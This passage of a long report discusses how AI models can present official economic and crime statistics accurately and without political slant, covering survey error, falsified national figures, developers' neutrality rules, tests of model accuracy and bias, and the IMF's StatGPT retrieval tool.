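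A low response rate widens the margin of error, and it can also bias the figure if some groups respond less often than others. Suppose a survey contacts 1,000 people in the labor force, 50 of whom are unemployed, a rate of 5%. If 10% of the unemployed and 20% of the employed respond, the survey counts 5 unemployed people and 190 employed people, a rate of 2.6%. Contacting ten times as many people would give the same wrong rate with a smaller margin of error.

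Agencies reduce this problem by giving more weight to groups that reply less often, such as young people. The correction works only if the young people who reply have similar jobs, on average, to those who don't.

ONS has enlarged its Labour Force Survey and resumed interviews in people's homes. It has also been developing a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, but warned in late 2024 that the new survey might not be ready until 2027. An assistant asked about British unemployment should check how ONS currently labels the figure. If the question is about a small monthly change, the assistant should mention the survey's problems and check whether payroll tax data show the same trend.

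### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Agencies and journalists sometimes leave out margins of error because they fear people will stop believing the numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants. One was a replication with a national sample that the researchers preregistered, committing to their analysis in advance. Another ran on the BBC News website.

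Participants read a short text containing a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true number could be higher or lower. Participants then reported how uncertain the figure seemed and how much they trusted it and its source.

People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range. This suggests that an assistant should write "between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000" rather than "this figure is uncertain". The range is also more useful, because a vague warning could apply equally to a good estimate and a terrible one.

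The experiments measured trust soon after people read a figure, and none used an AI assistant. They don't show how people react months later when an agency revises a number they had taken as exact. Stating the range at the start might protect trust when the revision comes, but this would need a separate test.

### Governments that did falsify their figures

In early 2007, Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistical agency. Official inflation then stayed far below most private estimates. The government had a financial motive as well as a political one to keep the official figure low, because payments on some of its bonds rose with official inflation. In 2011 it began fining economists who published higher estimates.

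The economist Alberto Cavallo checked official inflation figures against prices he collected from supermarket websites from October 2007 to March 2011. In Argentina, inflation in online prices was nearly three times the official rate. Supermarket prices might be a poor guide to overall inflation, so Cavallo used the same method in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. Online prices in those countries roughly matched the official figures, so the method is unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina.

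In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over the quality of its data, the first time it had done this to any member. It lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the consumer price index.

A large revision can correct deceptive figures, as it did in Greece. In 2009 the government raised its estimate of that year's budget deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%, and the final figure was 15.4%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found in 2010 that Greek authorities had deliberately misreported data. Prosecutors later charged Andreas Georgiou, the statistician who oversaw the final correction, with inflating the deficit, although Eurostat had accepted the figures.

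These cases show why an assistant shouldn't argue that a number must be right because it is official. They also show that outsiders can find strong evidence of tampering if they have independent data to compare with the official figures.

### Answering "these numbers are rigged"

People use "rigged" for several different problems, and each leaves different evidence.

| Problem | What it looks like | Evidence that would show it |
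|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Estimates jump around by amounts within the margin, in both directions | The published margin, and a fuller count that shows no steady lean |
| Revision | The agency changes an earlier figure and explains why | Late replies, new seasonal factors or tax records that account for the change |
| Poor coverage | The survey misses certain people or businesses, often for months or years | Falling response rates, or a lasting gap between the survey and fuller records |
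| Tampering | Someone changes data or methods to get the result they want | Documents, audits or testimony from staff, or an unexplained gap with independent data that opens after political interference |

A figure can be uncertain, revised and distrusted at once. The FBI's revised crime figures for 2022, for example, changed partly because many police departments had sent no data for 2021. Poor coverage and tampering can both lead to a large revision, so an assistant should look at why the agency made it and whether independent records agree.

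In December 2026, an assistant could answer a question about the American job figures like this:

> There's no good evidence that anyone has rigged the jobs figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises its estimates as more employers reply, then checks them against tax records. Those records later showed slightly fewer jobs than BLS had reported for March 2026, which doesn't fit the claim that the agency was hiding jobs in 2025. Staff losses and falling survey response are better reasons for caution.

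This answer works for a Trump supporter who thinks BLS sabotaged the president in 2025. For a critic who thinks Trump's appointee is now inflating the numbers, the assistant should replace the point about hidden jobs with the fact that BLS reported a job loss for November 2026 and cut its figures for the previous two months. The conclusion and the standard of evidence should stay the same.

The assistant can also help either user write an accurate complaint. A user can fairly criticize BLS for overestimating employment by 862,000, but saying it "invented 862,000 jobs" claims an intention that the evidence doesn't show. It is accurate to say that Trump fired the head of BLS after a weak jobs report, but not that he now writes the report.

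If someone had asked in 2013 whether Argentina's inflation figures were rigged, the same approach would have led to a different answer:

Argentina's official index very probably understated inflation between 2007 and 2011. Online supermarket prices rose nearly three times as fast as the index over that period, although in four other countries online prices matched the official figures. The government had replaced the official in charge of the index, and the IMF has censured Argentina over its data.

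## What political neutrality requires

A language model should give the same conclusion to a Trump supporter and a Trump critic who ask whether the job figures are rigged. Most people would call that neutral, but AI developers and governments use the word in several ways. Their published rules deal mainly with opinions and give much less guidance on choosing between two correct figures.

### What developers and governments ask for

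OpenAI's public Model Spec, last updated on October 29, 2026, describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

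Under OpenAI's rules, a model can take hints about tone, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists truthfulness and objectivity among the defaults that only explicit instructions can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the October version with the previous one and finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged. So a user who once told ChatGPT that they vote Republican hasn't asked for figures that favor Republicans. This matters more now because *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version also tells models how to use past chats and memories. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) did not let personalization override any principle above the level of a guideline, and objectivity is above that level.

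OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) identifies five forms of political bias. A model can present political opinions as its own, amplify the user's slant, dismiss the user's view, refuse to answer without good reason, or give asymmetric coverage. Coverage is asymmetric if it emphasizes one perspective or omits others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one. OpenAI accepts that an answer can be biased even if every fact in it is correct. It expects a model's reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral however slanted the question is, although the model may match the user's tone.

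This definition is about viewpoints, but an answer can cover viewpoints fairly while its figures favor one side. For example, an assistant asked about murder in 2023 could quote a Democrat and a Republican at equal length, then report that the rate was 20% higher than in 2019 without mentioning that it had fallen since 2022.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its goal "even-handedness". Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks Claude to be accurate, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, avoid volunteering political opinions, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On request, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognize. Anthropic has also trained its models on a trait that includes presenting "objective data" without pushing users to change their minds. But the U-3 and U-6 unemployment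 rates are both objective data, so the trait doesn't help a model choose between them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's broadest statement on Claude's behavior, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. But it supports rules when judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Both conditions apply to the choice of a baseline, because the choice is easy to justify after the fact and users on each side have a motive to influence it. A fixed default baseline is therefore consistent with the constitution.

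*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs US federal agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models. This Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-26-04, carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

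Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They can ask vendors for the results of bias tests and end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo covers only models that agencies buy, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The officials who judge whether a model is truthful about jobs or inflation have a conflict of interest, because they work for the president whose record those figures measure.

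Neither the memo nor the two companies' posts on political bias contain rules about official statistics, such as which measure a model should lead with, how far back it should go or when it should mention a revision. The omission is odd in the memo's case, because OMB also writes the directives for federal statistical agencies and could have referred to them. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added to the new Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

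### Why the slant of a question shouldn't change the figures

The developers' principles can support a rule about statistics, but someone has to supply the argument. It can go like this:

1. An assistant answers people with opposing political views.
2. The slant of a question is evidence about the person asking, but not about unemployment, crime or prices.
3. The right figures, measure, baseline and caveats depend on the facts and on what the person wants to know.
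4. So these choices shouldn't change with the slant of the question.

The first premise is what separates an assistant from a party's own researcher, whose allegiance everyone knows.

The second premise needs some care, because a slanted message can also contain evidence. A user who writes "my rent has doubled since Biden took office" gives the assistant information about their rent that may affect which figures are useful to them, while one who writes only "Bidenflation" gives it no information about prices.

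Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Before turning to that, here is what the conclusion means in practice. Suppose that in early December 2026 one user asked why Trump's economy was booming and another asked why it was collapsing. Both could get this answer:

> The economic data are mixed. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and unemployment was 4.0% in November. But employers were adding only about 47,000 jobs a month, and pay wasn't growing faster than prices.

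The assistant could then explain the growth to the first user and the weak hiring to the second, because that is what each asked about. Both would already have seen the figures that count against their view.

### When different questions deserve different answers

Questions from the left and right often differ in content as well as tone. In OpenAI's test set, a mildly conservative question is about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, and its liberal counterpart is about why conservatives oppose immigrants who come across that border. Readers shouldn't expect the same figures in both answers, because a good answer to the first might include estimates of public spending, while a good answer to the second would describe people's reasons and perhaps some polling.

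This is a good objection only to a crude version of the rule, under which every pair of opposing questions would get identical answers. The third premise of the argument above already allows for differences in what people want to know. The answer should stay the same when only the politics of the question changes. "Have prices gone up under this great president?" and "Have prices gone up under this useless president?" ask for the same thing and should get the same number.

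An assistant can stay neutral by restating a question without its slant and choosing figures that answer the restated version. For example, it can treat "Why did Biden's inflation wreck family budgets?" as a question about prices and pay from 2021 to 2025, and "Why won't anyone admit that Biden beat inflation?" as a question about how far inflation fell in those years. Although the restated questions still differ, both concern Biden's record on the cost of living, so both answers should include the rise in prices and the fall in inflation.

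Some questions contain a factual mistake as well as a slant. If a user asks why unemployment jumped in November 2026, the assistant has to explain that it fell slightly. This answer will be longer than the one given to a user who asks why unemployment fell, and it may feel less friendly, but the difference comes from the facts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention that an August update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

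An assistant can't fully correct for which questions people ask. If government supporters mostly ask about growth and critics mostly ask about grocery prices, each group can receive accurate, consistent answers and still miss the figures the other sees. Adding growth figures to every answer about groceries would be tiresome. The assistant should answer the question asked, and broaden the answer when someone asks for an overall judgment, such as whether the economy is doing well.

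### Measures that contain value judgments

Another objection is that the figures themselves aren't neutral, so treating everyone alike just spreads one set of values more widely.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova explains how values get into measurement. She describes "mixed claims", which are empirical claims about causes or statistical patterns in which at least one variable depends on a value judgment. For example, researchers can test the claim that commuting lowers well-being, but only after they have decided what it means for a life to go well.

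Some official statistics depend partly on value judgments. A price index, for example, has to combine the experience of rich and poor households. Suppose one household spends $20,000 a year and its costs rise 6%, while another spends $80,000 and its costs rise 2%. Together they need an extra $2,800 to buy the same things, which is 2.8% of their total spending. But the average of their two inflation rates is 4%, because that method counts both households equally instead of weighting them by spending. The main US and UK indexes weight by spending, which suits questions about the economy as a whole. Someone who cares most about how typical families are coping could reasonably prefer to count households equally.

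Statistics vary in how much judgment their definitions involve. LISEP's "true rate" of unemployment depends heavily on a view about how much pay is enough, whereas counting homicides takes very little judgment beyond the legal definition. These judgments also complicate OSR's decision to police only descriptive claims, since a descriptive claim can rely on a definition chosen partly for moral or political reasons.

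Alexandrova recommends that researchers make their value judgments explicit, check whether people disagree about them, and consult those affected, rather than give up on mixed claims or objectivity. An assistant can make the judgments explicit by briefly defining the measure it uses. When people disagree about the values and the choice would change the conclusion, it can give a second measure, such as U-6 when someone asks whether people can get enough work. Statistical agencies and developers should do the consulting, since they can do it long before anyone asks the question.

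The objection is right that no choice of measure is completely free of values, and that headline measures favor the values the agency adopted. But this doesn't justify choosing a measure separately for each user. If the assistant gave the 2.8% figure to people who sounded content with the government and the 4% figure to people who sounded angry, it would add a political bias to the value judgment already in the index. A headline measure at least has a public definition that stays the same when the government changes.

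### Equal treatment and false balance

A third worry is that an assistant trying to treat both sides equally will make weak claims look as good as strong ones. This is called false balance, and some definitions of neutrality make it more likely.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines neutrality as "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should agree that the AI's answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides.

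Equal approval from both parties is a good test of whether an assistant has described each side's arguments fairly, but it would be a poor way to choose statistics. Suppose 80% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats approve of an answer stating that murder fell 18.5% in 2025, while 55% of each group approve of a vaguer answer stating that crime trends are complicated. Applied strictly, the test favors the vaguer answer, even though both groups like it less and learn less from it.

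Anthropic's paired prompts, which request help with opposing sides of one issue, carry a similar risk. A grader checks whether the two responses have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, which is reasonable for most policy arguments. But if one user asks for evidence that murder fell in 2025 and another asks for evidence that it rose, a truthful model will have far more evidence to give the first. A grader who looked only for equal strength would mark the model as biased. Anthropic presumably doesn't want this result, since it also requires factual accuracy, but its grading criteria don't rule it out.

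A neutral assistant should apply the same standard of evidence to both parties' claims, even when the conclusions differ. If two users make opposing claims about crime, it can ask both for the same kind of support, such as national police data for a full year, and report that the data support only one of them. It should do this whichever party the facts favor. Murder rose in Trump's first term and fell in Biden's, and softening either statement to seem fair would make an assistant less neutral.

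An assistant should present both readings when the evidence is balanced, as it was when the two economists disagreed about November's jobs report. They had the same data and gave reasons that other economists would take seriously. A president backed the claim that BLS had hidden jobs in 2025, but the evidence from tax records and former officials from both parties' administrations was against it. A dispute deserves balance when people who have examined the evidence disagree about what it shows. Disagreement between political parties isn't enough, because either party could then create a controversy by denying a figure.

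### Credit and blame

Much of the political argument over statistics is about who deserves credit. An assistant with accurate figures can still get this wrong, because it is easy to confuse "growth was higher under Democrats" with "Democrats raised growth."

*Presidents and the US Economy* (2016), by the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Watson, compares growth over 16 presidential terms, from Harry Truman's elected term to Barack Obama's first. Because policies take time to work, Blinder and Watson credited each new president's first quarter in office to the previous president. The economy grew by an average of about 4.3% a year under Democrats and 2.5% under Republicans. The gap of 1.8 percentage points is large and statistically significant, though 16 terms is a small sample.

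Blinder and Watson looked for the cause of faster economic growth under Democratic presidents. If Democratic policies were responsible, the data should show more helpful fiscal or monetary policy under those presidents, but Blinder and Watson found no such pattern. Democrats instead benefited from milder oil shocks, faster productivity growth, better conditions abroad and perhaps more optimistic consumers. These factors explained roughly half of the growth gap between Democratic and Republican presidents, and the rest remained unexplained.

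The finding is more convincing because Blinder had served in Bill Clinton's administration and had no obvious reason to play down Democratic policy. Still, "luck" may not quite describe everything on the list. For example, a president's foreign policy can affect oil prices, and policies can affect productivity many years later, under another president.

The study separates three questions that political speeches usually run together.

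| Question | What Blinder and Watson found |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Growth was faster under Democratic presidents |
| Why did it happen? | Oil, productivity and foreign conditions explain part of the gap, and much of it is unexplained |
| Does policy deserve the credit? | Fiscal and monetary policy don't appear to explain the gap |

If a user asks whether Democrats are better for the economy, an assistant could write:

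From 1949 to early 2013, the US economy grew by about 4.3% a year under Democratic presidents and 2.5% under Republicans. The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Watson found that fiscal and monetary policy didn't explain the difference. Oil prices, productivity and conditions abroad explained about half, and the rest is unclear.

A Democrat might quote only the first sentence, while a Republican might claim that luck explains the whole gap, which the study doesn't show either.

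Few questions have been studied this thoroughly, and the truth-seeking principle in M-26-04 supports saying so when a cause is uncertain. An assistant should also require the same evidence for blame as for credit. If it requires a controlled study before crediting Trump for the fall in murder, but blames Biden for the 2022 inflation just because he was president at the time, it is biased even if both conclusions are right.

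### Loaded wording

A verb can imply a judgment about the size of a change. Unemployment can "rise", "creep up" or "soar" from 4.1% to 4.2%, and readers who skip the figures will get a different impression from each verb. Anthropic asks for neutral terms where possible, which for statistics usually means "rose" or "fell" followed by the figure.

Plain verbs can also understate a change, as "rose" does for the American murder rate, which went from 5.0 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020. An assistant could use "rose sharply" or "fell sharply" when a change is unusually large for that series, such as larger than the changes in nine of the previous ten years. A developer can set this threshold in advance and apply it to both good and bad news.

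Percentages make an increase look bigger than a decrease of the same size. If the murder rate goes from 5.0 to 6.6 per 100,000 people, it rises by 32%, but if it then returns to 5.0, it falls by only 24%. Under a 30% threshold, only the rise would count as "sharp". Setting the threshold in the units of the rate itself, here 1.6 murders per 100,000 people, avoids this.

Small words can also slant a statistic. "Unemployment fell, but employers cut jobs" sounds like bad news, and "employers cut jobs, but unemployment fell" sounds like good news, because readers tend to take the part after "but" as the main point. An assistant can start with the figure that answers the question most directly and then give the qualification, whatever the user's politics. It should also check its use of "only", "still" and "even", since "unemployment is still 4.0%" and "unemployment is only 4.0%" imply different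 opinions about the same figure.

Some phrases imply responsibility without stating it. "Presided over" implies more than "murder fell under Biden" but less than "Biden cut murder", which seems to be why campaigns like it. "During Biden's term" is duller but safer.

Users' questions can contain loaded language. One prompt in OpenAI's test set describes immigration as an invasion, and another describes border enforcement as racist militarization. OpenAI counts it as bias if a model amplifies such language or if it dismisses the user's view, for example by putting their phrase in scare quotes. The assistant can avoid both by using the agency's own term for what the figures count, such as "asylum applications", and answering without commenting on the user's wording.

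### Writing for one side

The discussion so far has been about users who want information. Many users want a speech, a post or a debate case instead, and the published rules allow an assistant to help. OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage makes an exception for people who ask for one side, and Anthropic wants Claude to be able to argue for most viewpoints. M-26-04 permits partisan judgments when the user prompts them.

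One of the traits Anthropic has used in training Claude is not producing rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views or serve as political advertising. A good campaign speech might do both. But Anthropic also tests Claude with requests for persuasive essays and treats refusals as a possible sign of bias. It probably means to allow ordinary help with persuasion and prevent propaganda and targeted messages, but it doesn't say exactly where the line is.

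A one-sided speech can leave out a great deal without misleading anyone. Listeners at a rally don't expect the speaker to list the other party's achievements, so they don't take the omission as evidence that there were none. The speaker can choose the subject, appeal to values, use emotional language and pick the strongest true figures.

Listeners still expect each factual claim to be accurate. **In a one-sided text, an assistant can leave out facts that weaken the speaker's overall case, but not facts that would change what listeners conclude from a specific claim.** The table applies this rule to lines speechwriters might have requested in December 2026.

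| Line | Side | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Murder fell 18.5% in 2025." | For Trump | Fair | The speech doesn't have to mention inflation |
| "Inflation hit 9.1% under Biden. Now it's 3.7%." | For Trump | Misleading | It suggests that inflation fell under Trump, but it was 3.0% when he took office |
| "Inflation is higher than when Trump took office." | Against Trump | Fair | The speech doesn't have to mention the 2022 peak |
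| "A million Americans left the labor force in a year." | Against Trump | Misleading | Nearly all of the drop appeared when BLS adopted new population estimates |

Both misleading lines have accurate replacements that make a similar point. The Trump supporter could say "prices rose about 5% a year under Biden and have risen about 3.5% a year since". The critic could say "about 2 million Americans have been out of work for six months or more". An assistant should put the replacement in the draft and explain the change in a sentence outside it. It shouldn't fill the speech with counterarguments, because the user didn't ask for a debate. A separate note on how opponents will probably reply would be more useful to the speaker.

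A language model has to be equally strict with both sides. If it helps write one speech for a Democrat and one for a Republican, but corrects only the Republican's doubtful statistic, the speeches may look equally polished while only the Republican's is reliable.

What neutrality requires also depends on the kind of text. People know a speech is partisan, but they expect a fact sheet, a news summary or a chart of BLS data to give a fair overall picture. If a campaign wants a fact sheet with only favorable figures, the assistant can suggest a title that makes the purpose clear, such as "The case for the president's record", or add the main unfavorable figures.

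OpenAI argues that requiring explicit instructions for a change of factual stance keeps the change transparent. It is transparent to the person who gave the instruction, but the people who later read the post or hear the speech never see that instruction. When a company or party builds its own chatbot on someone else's model, the chatbot's users also don't see its instructions. Anthropic doesn't require customers who build such chatbots to follow its even-handedness standards, and they can set up Claude to reflect their own views. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier version of the Model Spec barred developers from presenting a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. A party's chatbot can therefore argue the party's case, provided that it tells users whose chatbot it is and its individual claims pass the same test as the lines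 in a speech.

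## What tests of language models have found

Researchers have tested whether language models report official statistics correctly, and AI developers have tested whether their models treat political opponents alike. The two kinds of test barely overlap. A model could quote every murder rate correctly and be equally polite to both parties, but still measure the change in the rate from 2019 for one president and from 2020 for another.

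### Getting the number right

In *StatGPT*, an IMF paper, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT the same seemingly easy prompt 25 times. They asked for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using data from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The results are given on the economics blog Conversable Economist.

| How they asked | Prompts | Correct |
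|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages probably count individual figures (each table needed 56), because 34% of ten tables isn't a whole number. The 17% row applies to someone who opens a new chat to ask about growth. The 14% is more surprising, since the loaded report was supposed to supply the answers. A long document full of similar tables may give the model more wrong numbers to pick from, but five prompts are too few to show that loading the report made the answers worse.

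The wrong figures were hard to spot. Tebrake and colleagues call them "dangerously 'reasonable'". Tebrake had warned in 2025 that people would get data from chatbots because it is easy, find the results plausible and ignore the disclaimer.

A British test suggests that some of the wrong answers AI tools give are real statistics that belong elsewhere. On June 4 and 5, 2025, two data scientists asked a range of AI tools how much UK GDP had changed in each quarter of 1973. The table shows some of the tools' answers, taken from the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025).

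| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS (official figures) | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first try | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second try | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Google's search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 13.2% or 3.7% |

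ChatGPT was wrong only about the first two quarters, the two that ONS had revised since 2018, so it may have found the old official figures. Google's summary gave two numbers for the last quarter, one of which was 3.7%. The four ONS changes compound to 3.7% over the year, so the summary had probably mixed in growth since the same quarter a year earlier, which is a different measure. A date or a label on the figures would have exposed either mistake.

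Perplexity gave a different answer on every run. Copilot answered correctly on some tries but not others. Claude found the right sources but didn't answer. Meta's Llama, which had no web access, gave figures for first-quarter growth ranging from −1.5% to 0.5% in four tries. These results come from one obscure question asked over two days, so they can't be used to rank the products, but they do show that one correct answer is weak evidence of reliability.

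### What a model remembers

In *Total Recall*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve and Carnegie Mellon University, studied recall from training more systematically. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024 version), without web search, for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. They requested each figure ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the typical size of the error (the root mean square error) in percentage points.

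| Series | 1950s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Annual inflation | 1.46 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth, annual rate | 3.68 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production growth, annual rate | 13.45 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

For recent decades, the model gave very accurate figures for unemployment and inflation. It did much worse on GDP and industrial production, which vary more from quarter to quarter. It tracked booms and recessions but missed most of the smaller swings.

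Even the best of these results would not be accurate enough to settle a political argument about last month's figures. An error of 0.07 percentage points hardly matters to someone asking whether unemployment was nearer 4% or 5%, but people argue over changes of 0.1 points. A user also gets a single answer, which is usually further off than the average of ten.

The study's most useful finding is that the model's answers seemed to mix revised GDP figures with first estimates, whichever the researchers asked for. When they asked for fully revised growth, the answers resembled a blend of about 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first published estimate, the blend was about 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. The model apparently could not keep the versions apart because it had learned from text written at different times, much of it without a clear date.

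The Bureau of Economic Analysis first published 3.4% for US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and then 4.3%. A model that recalled growth with the first of those blends would answer about 3.9%, which the agency never published.

Crane and colleagues also found that errors roughly doubled for the last year or so before the model's training data ended, when less had been written about the economy. The model still gave figures for later dates. These were forecasts, but such figures can look identical to ones recalled from training data. The prompt had told the model always to answer, so this doesn't show that it would give forecasts to an ordinary user.

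### How far the results apply now

None of these percentages is a fair estimate of an assistant's error rate in December 2026. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is several generations old, the British test covered products that were changing from day to day, and Conversable Economist doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT the IMF used.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) tested statistical reasoning by giving 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, mostly before mid-May 2026. The best scores for each company were 78% for xAI's Grok 4.3, 77% for Google's Gemini 3.1, 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 69% for Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The much older Gemini 2.0 scored lowest, at 55%, and newer models generally beat older ones from the same company.

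These scores understate what the models could do. Some questions on one exam depended on the answer to an earlier question, which the models hadn't seen. McGee and colleagues marked a model wrong if it recognized that information was missing and declined to answer, though an assistant would be right to do the same if it were missing an inflation rate. The exams also test general concepts, such as what a sample can show about a population, and a model could understand sampling but still give last year's unemployment rate as the current one.

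The error rates have probably changed since these tests, while the causes of error remain. Agencies still revise figures, websites still carry old versions, and similar measures still have similar names. Better recall does little to solve these problems, so the IMF has tried to remove the need for models to recall figures.

### How StatGPT finds a figure

The IMF built StatGPT with the software company EPAM. Its language model turns the user's question into a structured query in SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistics.

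StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for programmers working on the code, lists six steps. A user might ask StatGPT to "show the unemployment rate in the US over the last 5 years", an example from the Global Trusted Data Commons' *GTDC Portal User Guide*.

1. StatGPT puts the question into a standard form.
2. It picks out the country and the period, here the United States and the last five years.
3. It searches for a matching indicator, using keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model's reasoning.
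4. It chooses a dataset that contains the indicator, such as the *World Economic Outlook*.
5. It checks that the database has data for that combination.
6. It runs the query and formats the result.

The user sees a table, a chart and a link to the source, and can open a list of the processing steps. The design deals with most of the errors in the earlier tests. The number can't be a blend of two versions, because the database returns one stored value. Running the same query twice gives the same answer unless the agency has updated the data. The series also comes with its name and unit, so a reader can tell quarterly growth from annual growth.

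According to Tebrake and colleagues, StatGPT retrieves the exact published figure every time. Users can still get the wrong statistic, because steps 2 to 4 involve choices. In the portal guide, a user asks for Japan's government debt in 2023. StatGPT finds two relevant datasets and prompts the user to choose one. It sensibly recommends the *World Economic Outlook* for a general overview. The other option is a dataset on "portfolio investment in government debt securities". When the user picks this dataset, StatGPT prompts for the countries in which Japan holds these investments. The dataset therefore seems to cover Japanese holdings of other governments' debt, so its figures, though exact, would not show what Japan's government owes.

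The baseline has the same weakness, because the user's question sets the period. A perfect query would return 9.1% and 3.7% for a user who asked how far US inflation had fallen since June 2022, and 2.4% and 3.7% for one who asked how much it had risen since February 2026. Both users would get correct numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

A default date range can slant the result even when nobody intends it to. The portal offers periods of 5, 10 or 20 years, all years, or a custom range, and its guide shows US unemployment from January 2020 to December 2025. In yearly averages, starting from 2020 makes later governments look better on unemployment, as it does on murder.

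More searching can't correct this, because StatGPT ranks series by how well they match the user's words, not by fairness. The IMF already wants agencies to attach richer descriptions, or metadata, to each series. Agencies could use this metadata to mark the headline measure, list years that aren't comparable and supply a default baseline. StatGPT, or any other assistant, could then apply the same choices for every user.

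### Where StatGPT stands

StatGPT's code, published as EPAM's *StatGPT Backend* (2025), is open source, so other organizations can reuse it. EPAM was still updating it in April 2026. Outside AI programs, such as Claude Code, can use StatGPT's tools through a connector included in the software. The IMF also hopes to build a Global Trusted Data Commons, a single index of official statistics that AI systems can search. StatGPT already has a portal for it, though the portal's web address suggests it is a test site.

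In July 2025 the Market Research Society noted that StatGPT drew its data mainly from international bodies and had no connection to the UK's main services for national data. An assistant that relied on it at the time could not have answered many of the questions British voters ask. StatGPT's developers told the society that they wanted companies such as OpenAI and Google to send all statistical questions through it, which would make such gaps more important.

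Other programmers are building similar links. For example, cyanheads' independent *imf-mcp-server* lets Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex query the IMF's databases directly. By default it hides old editions of the data, such as the October 2025 *World Economic Outlook*. That is the right default for questions about the economy today, but an assistant would have to turn the old editions back on to judge whether a politician quoted a figure correctly last year.

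People without such a connector can get some of the benefit by asking in stages. According to Conversable Economist, the IMF's short-term advice is to start with the general subject, narrow it to one dataset and only then ask for the figure. That way, people can see which dataset is being used before they get a number.

### Tests of political bias

AI developers have mostly tested political bias on how models discuss opinions. OpenAI's test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A language model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1 on the five forms of bias in OpenAI's definition, with lower scores meaning less bias.

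The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models of 2025 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. This is direct evidence that a user's apparent politics can affect an answer, although the prompts differed in wording, and often in the question asked, as well as in slant.

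OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, most of which are not about politics, so the share among political answers could be far higher.

OpenAI's test has some weaknesses as evidence of how models present statistics. OpenAI used its own model to grade its models. More importantly, it left out web search, which an assistant would need to find last month's jobs figures. The grader also checked for missing viewpoints, but not for switches between the U-3 and U-6 unemployment rates.

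Anthropic tested language models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts on 150 topics. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model graded whether the two responses were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused to answer. The table shows the share of pairs graded even-handed in November 2025.

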